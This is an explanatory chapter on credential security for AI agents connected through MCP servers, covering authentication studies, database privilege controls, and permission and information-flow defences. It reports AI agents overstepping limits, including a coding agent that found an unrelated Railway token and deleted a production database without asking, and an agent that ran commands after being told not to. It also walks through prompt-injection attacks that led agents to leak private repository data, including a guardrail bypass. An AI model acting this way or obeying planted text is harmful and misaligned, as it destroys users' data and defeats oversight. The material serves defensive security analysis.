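The most basic question about remote servers is whether they require a credential at all. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find possible servers, sent each one an MCP greeting, and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 of these and found that 99 were real MCP servers.

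| What the server required | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No credential | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

At most about 30% of these servers could therefore use the step-up flow. A server that requires no credential has no scopes to limit the agent, and anyone who finds its address can use the same tools.

Many of the open servers probably do little harm. The researchers examined a random selection, and most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database that had mistakenly been left without a login. It exposed more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

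The study probably misses many well-protected servers, because the search engines can't reach servers on private networks. The researchers collected the data before the July 2026 specification, though OAuth had been part of MCP since March 2025. They attribute the weak protection partly to how fast the specification changed. Its first version, in November 2024, didn't require authentication for remote servers.

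Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. In 114 of the servers, anyone could register a new client and choose where the authorization server would send the one-time code. An attacker could register a client with their own address and send the victim a link to the genuine login page. If the victim approved, the code would go to the attacker, who could exchange it for a token. The secret in step 5 wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker started the process and would know it.

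A stolen token of this kind carries whatever scopes the victim approved. Narrow scopes would limit the damage only if the victim noticed that the link requested too much access. In 72 of the 119 servers, the approval page also didn't show where the authorization code would go.

The 119 servers aren't representative of all 2,428 because the researchers focused on servers that let clients register automatically, the feature behind the most common flaw. They also excluded 316 servers because strict company access controls prevented testing. The result shows that supporting OAuth doesn't make a server secure, but the overall share of flawed servers is probably lower than 100%. The July 2026 specification now discourages automatic registration and keeps it only for compatibility with older systems.

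### The 380 servers without OAuth

The situation appears much worse in a later study, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), which reports that 380 of 414 audited servers (91.8%) had no OAuth. Padilla, an independent researcher, searched eleven sources, including software directories and internet scanners, and confirmed 640 servers in July 2026. An automated program then tested 414 of them for security flaws.

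A server without OAuth may still require a fixed token or an API key, so the 91.8% were not necessarily open to anyone. Padilla counted open servers in only one of the four scans, where 106 of 464 (23%) had tools that needed no credential. The paper's discussion nevertheless calls the 91.8% "unauthenticated".

Padilla's choice of servers also inflates the figure. The audit left out servers that answered the first contact with an authentication error, which is how an OAuth server that follows the specification responds in step 1. The audit was therefore most likely to exclude the best-protected servers. This probably explains much of the difference from the earlier study, in which 30% of servers used OAuth.

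The audit is better evidence of what can go wrong on an exposed server. Padilla confirmed 68 vulnerabilities and reported them to the developers. The 640 servers also offered 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands without asking for a credential. Padilla identified these tools mainly from their names and descriptions, so some may be less dangerous than they look. Any that do run shell commands without a credential give a stranger the same power as an agent's shell.

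Padilla worked alone and hadn't yet measured how accurate each automated test was. The population of servers also changes quickly. Of the 464 found on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later. Padilla blames the lack of protection mainly on defaults, because the usual setup for a remote server has no authentication. Padilla recommends turning OAuth on by default, so that a developer has to choose to run an open server.

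### Database servers and the accounts they use

Even if a server handles the agent's token correctly, its own credential for the service behind it may be too powerful. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in MCP servers that use databases. Its search of 10,862 servers found 272 that used SQL, the standard language for database commands. The researchers downloaded the code of 254 of them.

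For each server, the study compared the permissions its set-up instructions called for with the commands in its code. It sorted both into three levels: reading data, changing data, and administration, which includes deleting whole tables. In 207 of the 254 projects (81.5%), the instructions called for a higher level than the code appeared to need. One project's instructions recommended an administrator account with full privileges for a server that only read three tables describing the database.

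The comparison can overstate or understate excess permissions. Some servers let the model write its own SQL, so they may need permissions that don't show in the code. A server that only adds records counts as matched even if its account can also delete them, because both actions belong to the same level. The study covers what the instructions recommend, but a careful user may choose a narrower account.

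Forty-seven projects explicitly asked for full administrator rights, but in 31 of them the code only read and added records.

Ma and colleagues also found passwords or complete login details in the code of 46 projects (18.1%). They excluded obvious placeholders, but they ran the servers with their own databases, so the study doesn't show how many of the passwords would work on other people's databases. One project used a built-in administrator password whenever the user hadn't set one. If a user kept that default and left the database reachable, anyone who read the public code could log in to it.

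To show the danger, the researchers set up a server meant only for reading reports and gave it an administrator account. Planted text then caused the server to send DROP TABLE, the SQL command that deletes a table. The command looked the same as an ordinary request from an authorised administrator, so the database accepted it and deleted a table of users' names and email addresses.

### Checking each command before it leaves

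The proposed defence, also called MAP, runs in the Linux kernel. An administrator sets the highest level of command that each MCP server may send.

| Ceiling | Commands allowed |
|---|---|
| Read-only | SELECT |
| Write | SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE |
| Admin | All commands |

When a server sends a message to the database, MAP identifies the program that sent it and finds the SQL command inside. If *P*(*p*) is the ceiling of program *p* and *C*(*m*) is the level of message *m*, MAP allows the message only if

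*C*(*m*) ≤ *P*(*p*),

where read-only < write < admin. The database then applies its own permissions as usual, so a command has to pass both checks. MAP can restrict a server this way even when several servers share one powerful account.

Only 123 of the 254 servers ran, mostly because the others had incomplete code or needed software or services the researchers didn't have. The researchers gave each working server the lowest ceiling that covered the commands in its code, and the legitimate commands they tried still worked. They also tried forbidden commands on servers with administrator accounts or built-in passwords. MAP blocked all of these commands, and none appeared in the database logs. When the researchers repeated the attack on the reporting server, MAP blocked the deletion.

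The defence made the average query 28 microseconds (4.4%) slower, which is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for each model reply. It also reduced the median number of queries per second by 13.6%, from 1,418 to 1,225, which could matter for a busy database.

The levels are coarse. A server that only adds records needs the write ceiling, which also lets it delete every record in a table. MAP also classifies each message by its first keyword. PostgreSQL, one of the two databases in the tests, can accept several commands in one message, so under the rule the paper describes, "SELECT 1; DROP TABLE users" would count as a read and pass. The accuracy tests varied capitalization and spacing, but each message appears to have held one command. The rule can also be too strict, because some ordinary queries start with the keyword WITH, which MAP classifies as administration.

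MAP also lets through any message format it doesn't recognise. The prototype handles plain queries, but many programs use prepared statements, which databases receive in a different format. An encrypted connection would probably bypass the check too, because MAP couldn't read the queries. The design also assumes the MCP server runs on the same machine as the database, which isn't true when a developer uses a cloud-hosted database.

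A separate database account with only the permissions the server needs would avoid these gaps, because the database would reject any command outside those permissions, however it arrived. Ma and colleagues accept that this is a strong alternative, but point out that someone has to create and maintain an account for each server, while many set-ups reuse an existing one. MAP could help in those cases, or serve as a second layer of protection behind a restricted account.

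MAP's ceiling also applies only to the programs an administrator has listed, so a coding agent that finds the database password in a project file could bypass the ceiling by connecting to the database from the shell.

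## The PocketOS database deletion

An agent can use any credential it can read, even one its user stored for another purpose. On 24 April 2026, an agent running in Cursor found such a credential and used it to delete PocketOS's production database, which the company's customers depended on. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its database ran on Railway, the hosting company whose incident report describes the theft of customers' AI keys in October 2026.

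### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes. When it hit a credential mismatch, it tried, without asking anyone, to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files.

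1. The agent searched for a credential and found a Railway access token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains through Railway's command-line program.
2. The agent used curl to send the token directly to Railway's API, along with the identifier of a volume and an instruction to delete it.
3. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. It held the production database, and its backups disappeared with it.

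According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds, and the newest backup he could recover was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Some later reports call the credential an AWS key, but Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token.

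When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Crane calls this a confession. It is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. The reply also quoted safety rules from the agent's instructions. Like an advisory budget, those rules worked only if the model followed them.

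### Two accounts of one token

Railway employee Abdelwahab gave the company's version in the blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the main events but differ on the token and the backups.

| Point | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The token's permissions | Every Railway token has full access, whatever its purpose | Narrower tokens existed, but this one covered the whole account |
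| Warning | Railway gave none when he created the token | The set-up process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick" |
| Confirmation before deleting | None | None, because the API carried out any request with a valid token |
| Backups | Gone with the volume | Deletion made them look unavailable, but Railway could still restore the data |

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the customer's agent had been "granted a fully permission API token" (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Crane had already rejected that description, telling critics, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age.

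Crane's distinction matters for judging the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't change what the agent could do. An agent with a shell and the developer's file permissions has the combined access of every usable credential in the files it can read. Giving the agent a narrow token therefore doesn't limit its access if the developer leaves a broad one in another file it can read.

### What Railway's narrower tokens would have allowed

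Railway's *Public API* lists three levels of API token, plus OAuth tokens for applications that act on a user's behalf.

| Credential | What it reaches | Could it delete the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can access | Yes |
| Workspace token | One workspace | Yes, if it is for that workspace |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Yes, if it is for production |
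| OAuth token | Workspaces or projects the user selects | Depends on the role the user approves |

Crane was therefore wrong that tokens couldn't be limited by environment or project. But the three API token levels don't limit what a token can do within its scope. In *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes*, Railway user 0xsikipon reports that even a project token can create, update and delete volumes, though it can't rename them.

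Crane needed a token for managing domains. If those domains belonged to production services, the narrowest suitable token would have been a project token for production, which could still have allowed the deletion. A project token for staging should have prevented it, because Railway accepts a project token only for the environment it belongs to.

OAuth tokens come closer to limiting actions. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* describes scopes based on roles such as viewer, member and admin. In the forum thread *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, a Railway employee told brezzy1337 that an OAuth token needs an admin scope to delete a service. Railway does not apply this check to personal API tokens.

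According to a reply to mariocodesforfun on Railway's forum, API tokens inherit the access of the user who creates them. A company could therefore add a separate user with a limited role and create the agent's token from that account. Another user in the thread asked for a read-only token to use with AI agents.

Administrators also can't fix the problem by restricting people's access to projects. Railway warns that turning on access groups, its feature for doing this, doesn't change what existing workspace tokens can reach.

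### Why a cap or an MCP scope didn't apply

A command like the agent's takes perhaps 150 text tokens to write, which costs about 0.4 cents at the earlier Opus price of $25 per million. Even if the model also reread 200,000 text tokens of cached conversation, the step would have cost only about ten cents. As in the Terraform case, no workable spending cap would have stopped it.

Railway also limits API requests, currently to 1,000 an hour on its Hobby plan and 10,000 on its Pro plan, but the agent needed only one request to delete the volume.

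MCP's scopes had no effect because the request never passed through an MCP server. Even a perfectly restricted server wouldn't have prevented the deletion, because the agent would still have had a shell and a powerful token in a file. Crane criticises Railway for encouraging agents to connect to production systems, and points out that it had promoted its remote MCP server only the day before.

### Recovery and reversible deletion

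Crane contacted Railway publicly within ten minutes of the deletion. More than thirty hours later, the company still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a message from Crane, dated 27 April, announcing that Railway had recovered the data. Cooper told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact, so most of the delay seems to have come before anyone able to fix the problem was working on it.

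According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" of customers' data in addition to any backups customers set up. But customers couldn't count on Railway to restore their data from these backups. Eleven days earlier, in *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) had asked Railway to recover production data after deleting the wrong volume with the same API operation. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and didn't mention an offsite copy.

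antjanlaban's case also shows a limit of least privilege. The service had two conflicting volumes, and antjanlaban intended to delete one of them. A credential for that task had to permit deletion, and it couldn't tell Railway which volume antjanlaban meant to keep.

Making the deletion reversible helps in both cases. Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before permanently deleting a volume, but the API skipped this delay. Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced that the API would wait 48 hours too. Railway also added a delay before deleting a volume's backups.

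The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used database at 6 p.m. on Friday, the delay ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most people are back at work.

The 48-hour window also doesn't cover every way of destroying data. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help in May 2026 after replacing a volume, and was told that the window applies to a deleted volume but not to a wiped one. Railway says that wiping a volume also deletes all its backups, and recommends exporting the database separately for this reason. An agent with the database password could also delete the tables inside a volume without deleting the volume.

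An independent backup protects against all these cases, provided that none of the credentials the agent can reach can delete it.

### Can an agent still "go rogue"?

Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's remote MCP server. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects to share, and the agent gets a short-lived token. Abdelwahab writes that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" because the server offers a predefined set of tools.

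Short-lived tokens would have helped in April. Railway says its OAuth access tokens expire within an hour, so one left in a file after earlier domain work would probably have expired before the agent found it. But an agent with a valid token could still do damage within that hour, since the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

A fixed set of tools also prevents the agent from sending arbitrary requests through the server. An earlier version of Railway's documentation for the server lists only a handful of tools, such as ones for listing projects and redeploying a service. But the current list has about sixty, and an agent could cause serious harm with just the ones that delete backups, turn off a database's point-in-time recovery and reset its password.

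One tool, railway-agent, passes plain-language requests to Railway's own AI agent, so it is hard to tell from the list what the tool can do. Abdelwahab says Railway's agent holds destructive changes for the user to review. For other tools, the server marks destructive actions, and hosts that follow the marking ask the user first, but a host that ignores it can call those tools without asking.

The default connection is also less restrictive than the one Abdelwahab describes. The server reuses the developer's existing login from Railway's command-line program. This keeps a long-lived token out of the editor's settings, but the developer doesn't choose which projects the agent can reach. Cursor and Claude Code can use this connection, while Windsurf and Devin support only OAuth. The server doesn't accept project tokens, so developers who want to limit an agent to one project have to use OAuth.

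Railway also offers a local MCP server, which can remove volumes. Before a destructive action, it returns a preview and requires the agent to repeat the request with "confirm" set to true. That may catch a mistake, but the agent can supply the confirmation itself. Crane asked for a step that an agent can't complete alone, such as approval by text message or email.

Railway's command-line program has a similar weakness. Its published source code includes an example that deletes a volume with the option --yes, which skips the confirmation prompt. The source code also mentions a two-factor check for users who have turned it on. If that check applies to deletion, it would be closer to what Crane wanted, because the agent would need a two-factor code from the user.

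The strongest objection to Abdelwahab's claim is that an agent doesn't have to use the MCP server. Railway's newer "railway api" command lets anyone logged in search the full API and run operations from a shell. An agent that can't find the right MCP tool could use this command instead. Harmful actions are therefore still possible, although Railway has made one kind of deletion reversible.

### Permission rules in the host

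Developers can also set limits on the machine where the agent runs. Claude Code has rules that deny an action, ask the user about it, or allow it. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* explains that Claude Code checks the rules in that order before it reads a file, runs a command or calls an MCP tool. Anthropic says a deny rule applies even in the mode that bypasses permission prompts.

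These rules work best for MCP tools, because each tool has a fixed name. A developer can deny Railway's tool for deleting backups and leave the tool for listing them available. Rules for shell commands are easier to bypass, as in the earlier curl example. A rule that blocks "railway volume delete" wouldn't match a deletion sent through "railway api". To close this gap, the developer could deny all Railway commands and allow only selected MCP tools. The agent could still write a script that contacts the API.

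Crane cites Cursor documentation describing guardrails that can stop destructive commands and tool calls. The guardrails didn't prevent this deletion, but Crane doesn't say whether they were turned on or whether Cursor asked for approval before running the command. The incident therefore gives little evidence of how well they work when turned on.

Crane also cites a clearer failure involving Cursor's Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from making changes until the user approves. One user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. In December 2025, a Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode.

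In Windsurf, the OAuth requirement gives users some protection when they connect to Railway's MCP server, because they choose which workspaces or projects to share. As with the other two products, that choice doesn't limit what the agent can do with a Railway token it finds elsewhere.

### Hiding credentials in a sandbox

A sandbox can keep the agent from finding the token, but the default settings may not. Once a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, shell commands can by default write only to the project folder but can still read most of the computer. Anthropic gives an example configuration that hides the user's home folder except for the project folder. This would protect a token stored elsewhere in the home folder, but not one in the project.

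Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, so its built-in tool for reading files could still open the hidden file. According to the University of Vermont's guide, the most common mistake is believing that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. A permission rule that blocks reading the file is better because Claude Code applies it to both the built-in tool and sandboxed commands.

By default, the sandbox also asks the user before letting a command contact a new internet domain. It would have asked before a request to Railway's API unless the user had already approved the domain. A developer who deploys to Railway may have done so, and all operations in Railway's API use the same web address. Approving the domain so that the agent can check whether a service is running therefore also allows it to send a deletion request.

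Two other defaults can weaken the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent can ask to run that command outside it. Anthropic provides settings to turn off both behaviours, and using them is sensible when an agent works unattended.

### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a proxy that adds a secret to the agent's requests so that the agent never reads it, like the Git proxy in Claude Code's cloud sessions. According to Anthropic, that proxy also checks which branch and repository a push is going to.

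A similar broker for Railway could hold Crane's token, forward requests to add or remove domains, and refuse all others. Railway's own API tokens didn't offer this restriction. The broker would have to read the contents of each request, because requests to add a domain and to delete a volume go to the same address. A broker that simply added the token to every request would have authorised the April deletion too.

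The arrangement also fails if the developer leaves another copy of the token on the machine. If the broker refuses a request, the agent may look for another way to finish the task, as the PocketOS agent did after the credential mismatch.

### A test database that was really production

In July 2026, an agent deleted production data without having to search for a credential. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) describes a developer who gave Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, access to the live database of a personal project. While repairing the database's structure with Prisma, a database management tool, the agent ran a command that compares two versions of the structure using a disposable "shadow database". The agent gave the production database's address as that of the shadow database, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

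In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Prisma's Madden (2026) explains that "prisma migrate diff" wiped the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation, even though the command sounds harmless.

| Control | PocketOS, April | Prisma, July |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding stray credentials | Would have helped if it covered the file | Wouldn't have helped, because the developer had provided access |
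| Rule against deletion commands | Would have helped only if it matched the request | Would probably have missed a command named "diff" |
| Credential that can't delete | Would have prevented the deletion | Would have prevented it, but could also block some repairs |
| 48-hour delay on deleting volumes | Would have made the deletion reversible | Wouldn't have helped, because the volume remained |

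A credential that worked only on a test copy would have been safer in July, because the agent could have repaired the structure there and someone could have reviewed the changes before applying them to production.

In version 8, Prisma removed the shadow database and the command for resetting a database. Madden argues that warnings don't work well on agents, partly because the error message often includes the option that bypasses the warning. An agent trying to finish its task may add that option. Madden has an interest in promoting the new version, but acknowledges that no tool can stop a program with the production credentials from connecting to the database directly.

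Prisma is therefore planning a service that works much like a credential broker. The agent would request a change to the database's structure, and the service would make a backup before applying it. The agent would hold a token for requesting changes but not the database login. The agent could still request a change that deletes data, so the backup would have to be stored where the agent couldn't access it.

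## The GitHub MCP server and the leak from private repositories

PocketOS lost its database because an agent found a credential with permissions its task didn't need. An agent can also do harm using only the permissions its task needs. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with GitHub's official MCP server, which lets agents read code and issues, open pull requests and do other work on GitHub. Text planted in a public repository led an agent to publish information from private ones.

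### From a public issue to a public pull request

The researchers set up a GitHub account with a public repository, which held a simple Pacman game, and several private ones with personal projects and information about the account's owner. Anyone on GitHub can open an issue on a public repository, so an attacker needs no special access to plant text there. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the attack:

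1. The user asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Anthropic's Claude Desktop application, to look at the open issues in the Pacman repository.
2. The agent went through the issues using the GitHub MCP server and read the planted one.
3. Following its instructions, the agent read the user's private repositories.
4. The agent opened a pull request on the Pacman repository that contained what it had found. Anyone could read it.

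The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* quotes the opening of the planted text, a complaint that the project's author isn't widely recognised. The text then instructs the agent to read the README of every repository the author has.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs argues that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Invariant Labs doesn't report how often the attack worked, and the model in its demonstration is now a year and a half old, so the demonstration shows that the leak was possible but not how likely it is today.

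Invariant Labs found no bug in the server's code, and argues that GitHub alone can't solve the problem by patching the server. Invariant sells software for controlling agents, but its argument is sound, because the server was built to carry out each of the requests.

In *Exfil through an approved tool*, Arora found no response from GitHub to the report. A community member filed an issue reproducing the attack in August 2025, and it went stale without an official reply. GitHub has since added several protections to the server and cites prompt injection as the reason for some of them.

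### Classic, fine-grained and app tokens

The user's task concerned one public repository, but the token also gave access to private ones. How easily a user can avoid this depends on the kind of token.

| Credential | Repositories | Actions | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic token with the "repo" scope | All that the user can access | Reading and writing | Until it expires or the user revokes it |
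| Fine-grained token | Those the user selects, under one owner | Those the user selects | Until it expires or the user revokes it |
| App installation token | Those where the app is installed, or fewer | Those the app has permission for, or fewer | One hour |

Classic tokens have no read-only scope for private code. In the MCP server's documentation, GitHub (2026) advises users to grant only the minimum scopes they need, then lists "repo" as the scope for repository operations. Many of the server's tools require "repo", so listing a repository's CI workflows takes the same scope as starting one.

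A fine-grained token lets the user select repositories and set each permission, such as issues or pull requests, to no access, read or write. A token restricted to the Pacman repository would have prevented the leak, because GitHub would have denied the agent access to the private ones. Using a different token for each project takes some extra work, but GitHub recommends it anyway.

A fine-grained token applies the same permissions to every repository the user selects. If the agent needs to read code in one and write to another, a single token has to allow writing to both.

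App installation tokens belong to an application instead of a person. GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* recommends apps over personal tokens for workflows that use several repositories, because apps rotate their tokens automatically. The tokens expire after an hour, but that wouldn't have stopped the agent in the demonstration, which could read and publish the data in one short session.

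Users of the remote server can also sign in through OAuth. GitHub (2025) introduced this for Cursor and several other editors, with short-lived credentials that refresh automatically. According to GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide*, the server then uses the step-up flow described earlier, but a user who approves the "repo" scope for one repository also approves it for the others.

### Every call permitted

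Suppose a developer's agent can read private repository P and write to public repository Q. The developer wants it to do two kinds of work:

- read P and answer questions about it
- read issues in Q and open pull requests there

The developer also wants to ban a third sequence, in which the agent reads P and then writes its contents to Q.

GitHub checks each call separately, so it allows a sequence of calls exactly when the agent's credentials permit every call in it. The first kind of work requires permission to read P, and the second requires permission to write to Q. Any credentials that permit both kinds of work therefore also permit the banned sequence, which needs only those two permissions. Removing either permission would stop the leak, but it would also stop one kind of legitimate work.

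Separate tokens don't solve this. If the developer ran two copies of the MCP server, one with a token that can only read P and another with a token that can only write to Q, the agent would still read P through the first copy and open the pull request through the second. The private text would pass between them in the conversation.

A service could also examine what the agent is about to write. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began checking tool calls to the remote server that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This check would have helped if a private repository had contained a password, but a scanner doesn't recognize a salary or a plan to move abroad as a secret, and usually doesn't recognize private source code as one either. An agent can also paraphrase what it has read.

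### What the server can hide or refuse

By default, the GitHub MCP server offers five groups of tools, which cover repositories, issues, pull requests, users and general context. Users can choose other groups, pick individual tools or exclude specific ones. A read-only mode removes every tool that can make changes, including any the user has explicitly requested.

Choosing fewer tools also saves money. GitHub (2025) found that loading only three to ten of the most used tools, instead of the default groups, cut the tools' use of the model's context by about 60% to 90%.

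Limiting which tools the agent can use is a less useful defence against this leak, because the tool that opens a pull request in Q can open one in any repository the token permits. The developer can't keep the tool for private repositories and remove it for public ones. Excluding only that tool isn't enough, because there are other ways to leak secrets. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warns that an agent following planted text could also put them in public issues and comments.

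The server hides tools that a classic token's scopes don't allow. It doesn't do this for fine-grained tokens, so an agent may try a tool and have GitHub reject the call. This wastes a request but doesn't weaken security, because GitHub still enforces the token's permissions.

Read-only mode restricts the server but leaves the token unchanged. According to GitHub's June 2026 documentation, some hosts, such as Windsurf, require users to write the token directly into a configuration file. An agent that can read that file could use the token to write directly through GitHub's API, much as the PocketOS agent did with Railway's API. A fine-grained token with only read permissions would prevent those writes.

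The server also filters what outsiders can put in front of the model by removing invisible characters, hidden HTML and parts of code blocks that readers wouldn't see on the page. GitHub's example of a hidden instruction is a request to list the user's private repositories, which is close to the Invariant Labs attack. But this filtering wouldn't have stopped that attack if the planted text was visible, as it appears to have been.

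Lockdown mode is stronger. When the user turns it on, the server withholds from the agent text in public repositories written by people without push access (permission to add code directly). But the agent can then no longer help with bug reports from the public, as the user in the demonstration wanted it to.

Lockdown mode may also have gaps. The tools that GitHub lists as affected all read a single issue or pull request, or the discussion attached to it. The list doesn't include the tools for listing and searching issues, which can also return text from outsiders. Unless lockdown mode covers those too, an agent listing issues could still read planted text.

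### GitLost

In July 2026 the security company Noma Security disclosed a similar leak it called GitLost. It affected GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs AI agents inside GitHub's CI system for jobs such as answering issues. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), Noma tested a workflow that read each newly assigned issue and replied with a comment. The workflow could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

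Noma's GitHub issue looked like a request from a sales executive. The agent followed it, fetched the README of a private repository and posted the contents as a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but adding the word "additionally" to the instructions got past them. Nobody had to approve the comment, so the attack didn't depend on a user who had stopped paying attention.

The workflow had more access than GitHub grants by default, and more than a workflow that only answers issues usually needs. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* explains that an agentic workflow can normally read its own repository and public ones, but needs extra authorisation to read other private repositories. Without that authorisation, the planted text could only have led the agent to publish what was already public.

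Agentic Workflows can also filter text by how far GitHub trusts its author. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes the levels:

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Merged | Code and pull requests that are already in the main version |
| Approved | Text from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Text from contributors, including first-time ones |
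| None | Text from anonymous users and newcomers with no history |

A gateway removes anything below the chosen level before the model receives it. GitHub now sets the level to "approved" for public repositories unless the workflow's author chooses another. This should hide issues filed by strangers from the model, though it is unclear whether the workflow Noma tested used the filter.

The filter is less restrictive than lockdown mode because a maintainer can let an outsider's issue through by adding a label. The maintainer has to spot any planted text first, which may be difficult if it resembles an ordinary business request. Merged content has the highest level regardless of who wrote it, so instructions hidden in a contribution would pass the filter once a maintainer merged it.

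GitHub Next acknowledged that the filter couldn't prevent leaks between repositories, because it controlled what the agent read, not where the data went afterwards. By 12 July, five days after Noma's disclosure, GitHub's gateway had separate protections against data flows from private to public. GitHub's *feat* (2026) added settings for workflows that need such a flow. Workflow authors can turn the protections off entirely or exempt particular MCP servers. In strict mode, GitHub allows only the exemptions.

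### What each remedy would cost

The table shows how four remedies apply to repositories P and Q. The last column covers a legitimate task in which the developer asks the agent to copy a bug fix from P to Q.

| Remedy | The attack | Ordinary work in Q | Copying a fix from P to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repository per session | Stops when the agent tries to read P | Continues | The developer has to carry the fix across |
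| Read-only access | Stops when the agent tries to publish | The developer has to publish the result | The developer has to publish the fix |
| Approval of each public write | Stops if the user notices the private data | Continues, with prompts | Continues, with a prompt |
| No public writing after a private read | Stops when the agent tries to publish | Continues | Stops, or needs approval |

Invariant Labs proposes the first remedy. Its example rule blocks any tool call to a different repository from the one used in earlier calls. The rule is easy to understand and stops the attack before any private data enters the conversation, but it also blocks work across two public repositories, where there is nothing private to leak.

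The rule works only if every call includes a repository. Some of the server's search tools take a free-form query instead, and a commit search that doesn't specify a repository covers all of GitHub. A complete rule would have to restrict those searches too. The July 2026 version of MCP removed sessions (GitHub, 2026), so a proxy also needs another way to tell which calls belong to the same task. The host can enforce the rule more easily because it has access to the conversation.

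GitHub offers a version of this remedy for Agentic Workflows, a setting that limits the agent to the current repository. On a developer's own machine, a fine-grained token for one repository has nearly the same effect. GitHub then blocks access to other private repositories, but the agent can still read public ones.

Read-only access works for tasks such as reviewing code or answering questions, but not for the task from the first section, in which the agent fixes a bug and opens a pull request. Data can also still get out in other ways. For example, an agent with a tool for fetching web pages can put private text in the address it requests, which sends the text to whoever runs that website.

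Approval keeps all of the agent's functions but relies on the user. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers can avoid the leak by checking each action carefully. A user could easily reject a pull request about someone's salary, but would find it much harder to notice twenty lines of private code in a pull request of 800 lines.

Asking the user for approval less often should help. If an agent makes sixty tool calls in a session and three of them write to a public repository, asking only about those three removes 95% of the prompts. The user is then more likely to read the rest, although approving three prompts a session without reading them can still become a habit.

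### Rules that follow the data

The fourth remedy needs a record of what the agent has already read. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a system that keeps this record by giving each tool result two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. The host combines the labels of everything in the conversation and checks them before the next tool call. The model doesn't make this decision, so planted text can't trick it into allowing a leak.

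If the agent has read sources with permitted readers *R*₁, *R*₂, …, *R*ₙ, anything it writes may contain information from all of them. A destination with readers *D* is therefore safe only if

*D* ⊆ *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ.

For example, suppose Ana and Ben can read P, and Ana, Ben and Cleo can read another private repository. After reading both, the agent may write to P but not to the other repository, because Cleo would gain access to P's contents. Everyone can read Q, so the agent may not write there either.

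Applied strictly, this rule also prevents accidental leaks, such as an agent pasting an internal address into a public bug report. But it also stops a developer from copying a fix from P to Q. For coding agents, Microsoft suggests a looser policy that blocks the agent from writing publicly only when the conversation contains both private data and untrusted text.

| What the agent has read | Labels on the conversation | Can it write to Q? |
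|---|---|---|
| An issue in Q | Untrusted, public | Yes |
| A file in P | Trusted, private | Yes |
| Both | Untrusted, private | No |

The second row lets the developer's request succeed but also lets the agent publish private data by mistake. In practice, the request may still fail. GitHub's *ifc* (2026), which defines the labels for the MCP server, treats files in public repositories as untrusted because anyone can contribute to them. An agent normally has to read Q's code before adding a fix to it. Once it has read both repositories, it can't open the pull request without approval, even if the developer wrote every line in Q.

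Labelling something as trusted is also risky. Microsoft describes issues in private repositories as trusted, while GitHub's May 2026 definitions treat all issues as untrusted. GitHub's choice is safer because a support team might copy a customer's email containing planted instructions into a private issue. Under Microsoft's version, an agent could read the email, follow those instructions and publish private data without triggering the policy.

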